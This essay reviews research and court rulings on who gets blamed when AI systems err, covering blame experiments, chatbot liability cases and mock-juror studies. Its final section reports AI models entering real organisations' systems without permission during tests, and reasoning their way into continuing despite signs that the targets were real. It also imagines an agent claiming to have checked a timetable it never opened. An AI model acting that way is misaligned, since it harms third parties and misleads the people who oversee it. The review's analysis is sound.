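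When Brown asked only for money, adding the developer lowered Brown's blame score from 50 to 36, although the new story gave participants an extra reason to blame Brown. The AI's score hardly changed. The developer received 82, while the average scores for Brown and the AI fell by a combined 18 points or so, so most of the developer's blame was additional. The drop in Brown's score was only just statistically significant and comes from comparing participants in different experiments. The developer had also behaved badly in both versions, so the results don't show how much people would blame a careful developer.

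In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When Brown asked only for money, the tool's blame score was 79, the language model's 70 and Brown's 28. When he ordered the crime, his score was 93 and both components scored close to 50.

The path model doesn't easily explain why the tool received more blame than the language model that directed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that when two parties are of the same kind, people put more blame on the one closer to the harm. The story also said that the tool took the customers' login details "autonomously", which may have made it seem less like an instrument. Brown, the user, made the same request as in the second experiment, but his blame score fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two components.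 The way a system is described can evidently affect how much blame its user gets, even when no one acts differently.

### Seeing a mind in the software

Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI decided, while other researchers have varied how much of a mind it seems to have. Psychologists divide mind perception into agency (the ability to think, plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel).

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, December 2024) reports three studies of how perceiving a mind in AI affects blame. The data date from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so few participants can have had long conversations with a chatbot like today's. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility, in percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.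 For each extra point of perceived mind on a scale from 1 to 7, participants assigned about 4 percentage points more to the AI and about 3 fewer to the company.

That was only a correlation, so Joo then gave some participants an AI with a personality. One system, which put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, was described as Tay, a tall man of 30 who liked hiking and had a dog. This raised the average rating of the AI's mind only from 2.3 to 3.0, still below the middle of the scale, but participants blamed the AI more, by about two thirds of a point out of seven. In the third study, about an AI called Tony that had shown violent videos to a small child, participants also blamed the AI more when it had a personality, though the evidence was weaker. People always blamed the company more than the AI.

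People can see a mind in an AI without thinking it is free to decide. Nyilasy and colleagues measured both perceptions in their bank-team experiments. Perceived mind did not explain why people were assigned more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI, but perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of a 12-point difference in one experiment. The researchers compare an AI with the mechanics in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. People blamed the mechanics less than the executives because the mechanics were acting under pressure, although nobody doubted that they had minds. Similarly, someone may think that an AI understands loan applications well but has no say in how the bank uses it.

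Research on robots also mostly finds that people blame a system more when they see it as more of an agent. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a robot that followed orders about as much as they blamed its surroundings. They blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the person working with it. But in another study, people attributed more responsibility to partners in which they saw less agency.

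*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covered 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour, among other things, can lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. Few of the studies measured this perception directly, so the review also counts blame as a sign of it. Studies that infer the perception from blame can't show that the perception causes blame, so the review supports that link less than it appears to.

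People may hold software partly responsible even if they don't see it as an agent. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study in which a driver used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible for successes and failures while insisting that it was just a tool. Asking users whether they think of their chatbot as a person is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will blame it.

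### Does the blame move or add up?

Joo's studies suggest that whether blame moves from people to the AI depends partly on how participants are asked to assign it. In the first and third studies, responsibility had to total 100 per cent, and the company's share fell as the AI's rose. In the second, participants rated each party separately, and blame for the AI rose without any significant fall for anyone else. If anything, blame for the others tended to rise too. This result is consistent with the fixed total having produced some of the apparent shift in the other two studies.

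Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because Brown's score also fell in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, where the ratings were separate. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether each was a human or a machine. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and being a machine made no difference. That conflicts with the role-swap experiment, in which people blamed the human more for the same act.

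Using AI can also increase the blame its user receives. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues found that British participants blamed someone more for harmful output produced with a language model than without one. Personalising the model for the user generally didn't change the blame, but it did increase the credit the user received for good results. Someone who thinks the user should have done the work alone, or at least checked it, has reason to blame the user even if they also blame the AI.

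*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, found a similar pattern in mental health support. Its 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a chatbot or telephone helpline that a clinician had recommended. The chatbot or helpline worker responded with high, medium or low empathy. Participants blamed the chatbot about as much as the human worker. But they gave more total blame to the three parties in the chatbot story, so some of the extra probably fell on the developer and the clinician.

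When the human worker was uncaring, participants blamed him far more than the person who had trained him. With the chatbot, they did not clearly distinguish between the software and its developer. They seem to have thought that a developer is more closely connected to a chatbot's words than a trainer is to an employee's. One participant wrote that a computer program "cannot carry ANY culpability", while another thought the assistant should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language.

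Participants also thought an unempathetic human worker could foresee the harm better than an equally unempathetic chatbot, but they didn't blame the human more. This fits poorly with the path model, which treats the ability to foresee harm as part of the capacity to prevent it. Perhaps participants thought anyone offering mental health support, human or machine, has to meet the same standard.

### When the company takes the blame

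In customer service, by contrast, *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone and Meyer-Waarden, 2023) found in three experiments that customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human employee did. Customers didn't hold the chatbot responsible because they saw it as having no intentions and no control over what it did. They mainly felt frustrated.

This is what the path model predicts for a tool. It also suggests that a company takes more of the blame for wrong answers when it replaces its ticket clerks with a chatbot. A customer can put a clerk's wrong answer down to that clerk's carelessness, but with a chatbot there is no clerk to blame instead of the company. People don't need technical knowledge to blame those behind the software. In the interviews by Banks, even participants who didn't use AI blamed programmers for a chatbot's bad behaviour.

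Pavone and Meyer-Waarden suggest that human-like visual cues might soften customers' judgements of the company. A name and a face could give customers someone else to be annoyed with, much as the AI described as a hiker and dog owner did in Joo's study. Seeing human characteristics in the chatbot also helped customers cope with the failure and recover emotionally, so the company may benefit even if they don't blame the chatbot.

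The same cues could backfire. Mercieca and Castillo (2026) argue in *Who is to blame when AI fails?* that human-like chatbots lead customers to expect more competence and accountability, which may make them react more strongly when the chatbot fails. A face might therefore reduce the company's share of the blame but increase the total. A company that judged the design only by how customers divided their blame could miss this increase.

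What a chatbot says after an error may also affect whom users blame. Most chatbots apologise in the first person, which presents the software as the party at fault. Ashktorab and colleagues ask what would happen if the apology instead blamed the code or the company that deployed the chatbot. They did not test this, but the path model suggests that naming the company would remind customers that it was obliged and able to prevent the error.

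Human-like cues often include a gender, and people may then apply gender stereotypes when judging a system's errors. Stedtler and Leventi cite an experiment in which male participants preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. They worry that people who learn to expect apologies from female-sounding machines will expect more of them from women. There is some evidence that habits carry over from robots to people, but Stedtler and Leventi's claim about blame is an argument that they don't support with new measurements.

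### Why the results conflict

"People blame the AI more" can mean that they blame it more than the user, more than the company, or more than they would blame a person who made the same mistake. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the AI that chose to hack the bank got more blame than its user but less than a human hacker. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to a machine and to a person who performed equally well. On average, people held the machine less responsible than the person. This is compatible with studies in which the machine gets most of the blame among those involved in a single story.

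The studies also differ in what happened, who judged it and how they could answer.

| Study | What went wrong | Who judged | Parties they could blame | Total fixed at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | Bank hacking | Onlookers | AI and user; developer in one experiment | No |
| Joo, first and third studies | Discrimination, violent videos and other moral violations | Onlookers | AI, programmer, company and others | Yes |
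| Joo, second study | Unfair vaccine queue, censored news | Onlookers | AI, programmer, company, government | No |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Lending errors and discrimination | Onlookers or imagined team members | Employee and partner | Yes |
| Qiao and colleagues | Self-harm after mental health support | Onlookers | AI or human worker, developer or trainer, clinician | No |

The type of failure probably explains much of the difference between the bank and the customer service desk. Hacking a bank seems intentional, so people look for whoever decided to do it, and an AI that chose the method is an obvious candidate. A chatbot that gives a wrong departure time has not decided to mislead anyone, so people ask who should have prevented the error, and the company is a better answer. If this is right, the traveller would blame an AI agent more for buying a first-class ticket without permission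 than for mistyping the time, even if the ticket cost less than the missed train. However, Nyilasy and colleagues found that the human's extra responsibility was similar for falsified records and a filing error, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

Onlookers have less at stake than the people involved. Someone who has missed a train wants a refund, which the software can't pay, so they have a practical reason to focus on the company. Someone who may have contributed to the failure has a reason to blame the AI. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people held AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. Nyilasy and colleagues found the opposite of this scapegoating, but their participants had nothing at stake.

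The list of parties that participants may blame can also produce a result by itself. Nyilasy and colleagues' sliders let participants blame only the employee and the partner. Adding a developer gives people who won't blame software a more natural answer, and in Carro and Lagnado's experiment it reduced blame for the user. For this reason, mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) divided blame once with the AI on the list and once without it.

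### From written scenarios to real failures

Most of these studies ask people to judge stories, which give them information that users have to work out for themselves. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. A traveller who finds a wrong time in a calendar often can't tell how it got there, and may rely more on impressions, such as whether the software has a name or writes like a person. Human-like cues could therefore matter more in real life than in stories that state the cause.

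The questionnaires also make everyone think about blame. Real users may not think about it if they miss the error or if a human-like chatbot makes it seem normal. People who blame someone aloud usually need grounds. Malle and colleagues point out that blaming a person can do damage, so others expect the blamer to justify it. A customer who accuses a clerk of carelessness may have to back this up, but a participant who assigns blame with a questionnaire slider does not. Someone who shouts at a chatbot hardly has to either, so in practice people may blame software more freely than they would blame a person on the same evidence.

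Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that their experiments record what people say rather than what they do, and Joo makes a similar point. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which changes to a story raise or lower blame than of how many users would blame an AI after a real failure. Carro and Lagnado repeatedly found, with different groups of participants, that blame in these stories depends on who chose the method, so that finding is fairly secure. The exact scores of 78 and 45 have no obvious equivalent outside the questionnaire.

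People who blame a system more will not necessarily stop using it. In Joo's second study, participants blamed the AI with a personality more but liked and trusted it no less. Zhou and colleagues found that people held machines less responsible than human partners but relied on both about equally. *Blame games* (2025), an experiment with 250 participants, found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or severe. Users may therefore blame an AI for a mistake without being angry enough to stop using it.

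## Who has to answer for the error when the AI cannot?

People can put most of the blame for an error on an AI, but the AI can't make up for it. It has no money to pay compensation, nobody can sue it, and courts can't punish it. Unless someone else answers for the error, the person it harmed bears the loss.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claims case about an airline that refused to take responsibility for its chatbot's error. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims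 made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week. The airline would not pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given them misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often quote it as the airline's own claim. He called the argument remarkable, because a chatbot is just part of a website and a company is responsible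 for everything on its website.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Users may think "I should have checked" after an error, and here the company made the same point in its defence. Rivers rejected the argument because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more accurate than another. Moffatt may well have regretted not opening the link, but the legal question was only whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

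Most people seem to agree with Rivers. The polling company YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, probably in 2024, since it describes the airline's case as recent. For inaccurate information from a chatbot, 54 per cent put most of the blame on the company using it, 26 per cent on the chatbot's developer and 3 per cent on the customers. Another 3 per cent blamed nobody. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* presents the same figures as answers about who should make sure the information is accurate. That question differs from who is to blame, because someone can have a duty to prevent errors and still not deserve blame for a particular one.

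Seventy-one per cent of respondents said that companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, slightly fewer than the 76 per cent who said so for customer service staff and the 79 per cent for websites. Rivers made no such distinction. The low figure for customers doesn't mean that users rarely blame themselves, since respondents were judging customers in general and could name only the party most to blame.

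### Later rulings

A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but some have since reached similar results. In Germany, a cosmetic treatment company's chatbot falsely told visitors that the company's managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this ruling and the Canadian one as early signs that judges will hold chatbots' statements to the same standards as fixed text.

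The company had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that the material it drew on did not contain the error, and that people know AI makes mistakes. The judges replied that the company decided how the chatbot could answer. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter, so it could have done this before launch. The judges left open whether they would have decided differently if a user had provoked the error with a leading question.

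Later that month, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on an AI summary like the one that misled the traveller. Google's search box had suggested searching for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and the resulting summary confirmed the suspicion because the AI had mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, so the court treated the summary as Google's own statement.

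Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete claim, the newspaper is responsible for it even if the article inside corrects it. The judges also said the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. In Luhmann's terms, they expected people to have confidence in the summaries and did not hold that confidence against the claimants.

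However, the claimants were publishers whom the summary had maligned, not readers who had relied on it, and the court ordered Google to stop making the claims rather than to pay damages. So the ruling doesn't establish that Google would owe the traveller a new ticket. Google plans to appeal, according to the magazine Security Management. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on company liability through different areas of law, but the Hamm case can also go to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that another German decision took a different approach from the Munich ruling.

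In China, a user who had relied on a chatbot's answer lost his lawsuit against its developer. The news outlet Sixth Tone reports that a man surnamed Liang asked an AI about a university in June 2025, and that it invented a campus. When he proved it wrong, it offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation and suggested that he sue through the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that Chinese courts hold a provider liable only if it was at fault. The Hangzhou court also held that an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's representative, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

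The Canadian and Chinese results can be reconciled by looking at what each chatbot was authorised to do. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, including those about fares, whereas Liang's chatbot offered money without its developer's authorisation. Hawley's account of trust suggests the same distinction. Passengers can reasonably treat an airline chatbot's statements about refunds as the airline's own commitment, but a general chatbot's offer to pay damages hardly commits anyone.

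### The responsibility gap

After the Hangzhou judgment, only Liang was left to bear the consequences of the error. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would increasingly cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control the machine and foresee what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither could have predicted. If responsibility requires control, nobody is responsible for those actions. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought society would have to accept it or stop using such machines.

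The main reply is that people can answer for the decision to use something unpredictable. A railway company can't know which questions its chatbot will get wrong, but it can know that there will be some. It also decides how much to test the chatbot and whether to keep a telephone line open. The Hamm judges reasoned similarly that, although nobody could trace how the chatbot had arrived at a particular answer, the company had still decided to use it.

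The Munich judges treated the risk that nobody would have to answer for the error as a reason to hold Google liable. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have had no remedy, because it could not sue the owners of the linked websites for something they had never written.

This reply closes the gap in liability better than the gap in blame. Suppose a developer tests its booking agent thoroughly and warns users about the remaining errors, but one of those errors still makes a traveller miss a train. Few people would think the developer deserves much blame, yet the law can make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, point to strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. The European Union will apply this rule to AI products released from 9 December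 2026. The paper also cites an American judge's 1944 argument that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public.

### Whose agent is it?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, propose treating AI agents as "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company would be liable for an AI's summary just as if a human writer had written it, and bound by an AI's contracts just as if an employee had made them. Otherwise, companies could replace writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper software and also escape liability. Schneier and Sanders accept that this rule may make some AI products unprofitable.

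The argument about incentives is convincing, although one of its figures is probably too high. The estimate that Google produces 16,000 AI summaries with errors every second is based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and more than five trillion searches a year. It would be right only if every search produced a summary.

The Hangzhou court rejected the idea that an AI can be an agent in the legal sense. That doesn't defeat Schneier and Sanders's proposal, since Rivers and the Munich judges held companies responsible without treating the AI as an agent. It is harder to say who "deploys" an agent that users direct themselves. A traveller who tells an AI agent to book a trip has arguably deployed it, and might have to pay for a hotel room it booked by mistake. Schneier and Sanders presumably mean the company that offers the agent, since they ask whether Visa will take responsibility when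 its AI buys something a customer doesn't want. But if users run the agent themselves, as with OpenClaw, there may be no such company.

The rule also doesn't settle how the firm that offers a service should share the cost with the firm that built the model. Under a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027, developers and deployers of automated systems that contribute to unlawful discrimination will each be liable according to their share of the fault.

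### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

When several parties contribute to a harm, American juries often decide how much of the fault belongs to each. The AI never appears on a real verdict form, so real verdicts can't be used to measure how much fault jurors would assign it. Nguyen (not the philosopher of trust) and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 199 American participants.

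Participants first learned that an action counts as legal fault if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and it made that sort of harm foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four scenarios. In every scenario, a victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the AI's user and the company that had developed and deployed the AI. The table shows how often participants gave the AI some of the fault.

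| Scenario | What happened | Verdicts that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, some with other software, and a scammer used one to deceive her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and also fasted on a friend's advice | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for other users | 39.6% |
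| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One participant gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the data loss because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more inclined to blame the AI in the scenarios.

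In the second phase, participants learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they had to divide all the fault among the other three parties. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Many others moved at least part of the AI's share to parties other than its creator.

In their first verdicts, three participants had divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. The table shows their second verdicts and what the author would recover under rules that deduct the victim's share and make each defendant pay only its own.

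| What happened to the AI's 15 points | Author / company / editor | Recovered if both defendants can pay | Recovered if only the company can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company took them all | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| The author and editor took more than that | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to anyone but the company. This happened in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, or 73 per cent. The blame went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. But this count includes people who only scaled up the shares in their earlier verdict, as in the middle row. If leakage means that the victim or user took on more blame than scaling would explain, it occurred in 26 of 95 verdicts,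 or 27 per cent.

The higher figure depends on assuming that a company should absorb all the blame for its AI, which is reasonable, but nobody had asked the participants to follow that principle. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame to victims and users. Even that may be slightly too high, because some participants may have changed their minds, and there was no comparison group that gave a second verdict while still able to blame the AI.

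### What a few points of fault can cost

A few American states, including Maryland, still follow contributory negligence, a rule under which a victim who bears any fault recovers nothing. Suppose a juror assigns no fault to the victim, 60 per cent to the company, 25 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company takes over the AI's share, the victim can recover the full $100,000. If the juror instead moves 3 points from the AI to the victim, the victim gets nothing. In a state that only reduces the award by the victim's share, those 3 points would cost the victim $3,000.

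Many other states let victims recover unless they bear about half of the fault or more. In those states, scaling up the shares can cancel the compensation. Suppose a juror first assigns 45 per cent of the fault to the victim, 25 to the company, 15 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company takes over the AI's share, the victim stays at 45 per cent and recovers $55,000. If the juror instead removes the AI's share and scales up the others, the victim's rises to 45 / 0.85, or about 53 per cent, and the victim recovers nothing. So the lower count omits some verdicts that could deny a victim any compensation.

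Jurors might prevent this if they knew how their verdicts would affect compensation. In the third phase, participants learned the compensation rules, and a calculator showed them the consequences as they entered their percentages. Among those who learned a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 verdicts moved across it, nine of them in the victim's favour. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which raised the possible compensation from nothing to $51,000, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Participants who explained a change never mentioned the money and usually cited a new fact or argument about the case.

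Nguyen and colleagues recommend making every careless deployer or user of generative AI liable for the full amount the victim is owed. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, the author in the third row would recover $75,000 instead of $30,000 if only the company could pay. The rule wouldn't help victims who had taken on the AI's share themselves, and it could be hard on small companies.

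The participants all had degrees and decided without hearing from lawyers or other jurors. Unlike real jurors, they were first allowed to blame the AI and then learned that they couldn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the AI's share of the blame can shift to victims and users than of how often this would happen in court.

### The moral crumple zone

A user who takes on the AI's share of the blame resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

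But the nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame. The editor in the leaked manuscript scenario knew to ask permission before uploading a friend's novel, and could have written the feedback unaided. The restaurant owner is a more plausible crumple zone, because the owner had no technical skills and no role in managing the server, while the company could easily have made its AI ask before deleting files. To show that someone is absorbing blame for others, we have to show that they had less ability or duty to prevent the failure than the blame implies, not just that they were closest to it.

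Evidence from driving also suggests that people don't always blame the human. One study that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that when both members of a driving team made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less than the human, but another found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

Elish's idea applies best to people who have to supervise a system someone else chose, like the imagined bank employees in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues. Such employees have a duty to check the system but may lack the time or information to do it properly. The idea doesn't cover the novelist whose book was leaked, who wasn't operating the AI but could still lose compensation when mock jurors reassigned the AI's share of the blame.

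### A faulty set-up or a badly behaved model?

A company that clearly has to answer for a failure can still explain it in more than one way. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered three organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. It later found a fourth incident. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the test environment and a misconfiguration left it connected.

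At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. The company said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on Claude's own statements. Users face the same problem when a chatbot explains its own mistake.

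Anthropic tested the first explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. A third had originally stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

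Both explanations can be correct, though Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the explanations call for different people to act. If the configuration was at fault, the partner and Anthropic need to isolate their tests and check that they have done so. If the model's conduct was at fault, Anthropic has to change how it trains and tests its models, and anyone who gives such a model access to real systems has reason to limit what it can do there.

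Another incident suggests that fixing the configuration would not have been enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In a later simulation of the first Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

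Air Canada blamed its chatbot to avoid responsibility, but Anthropic accepted more responsibility by blaming its model, because it had trained the model while a partner had built the test environment. Blaming an AI therefore excuses a company only if the company can treat the AI's conduct as someone else's concern. Companies also have an interest in the outcome of such investigations, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the records and question its staff.

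The wrong time in the traveller's calendar could likewise have more than one explanation. If the calendar was set to the wrong time zone, the traveller or the booking service can correct the setting. If the agent reported checking a timetable it never opened, the traveller can restrict what the agent does or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain the model.
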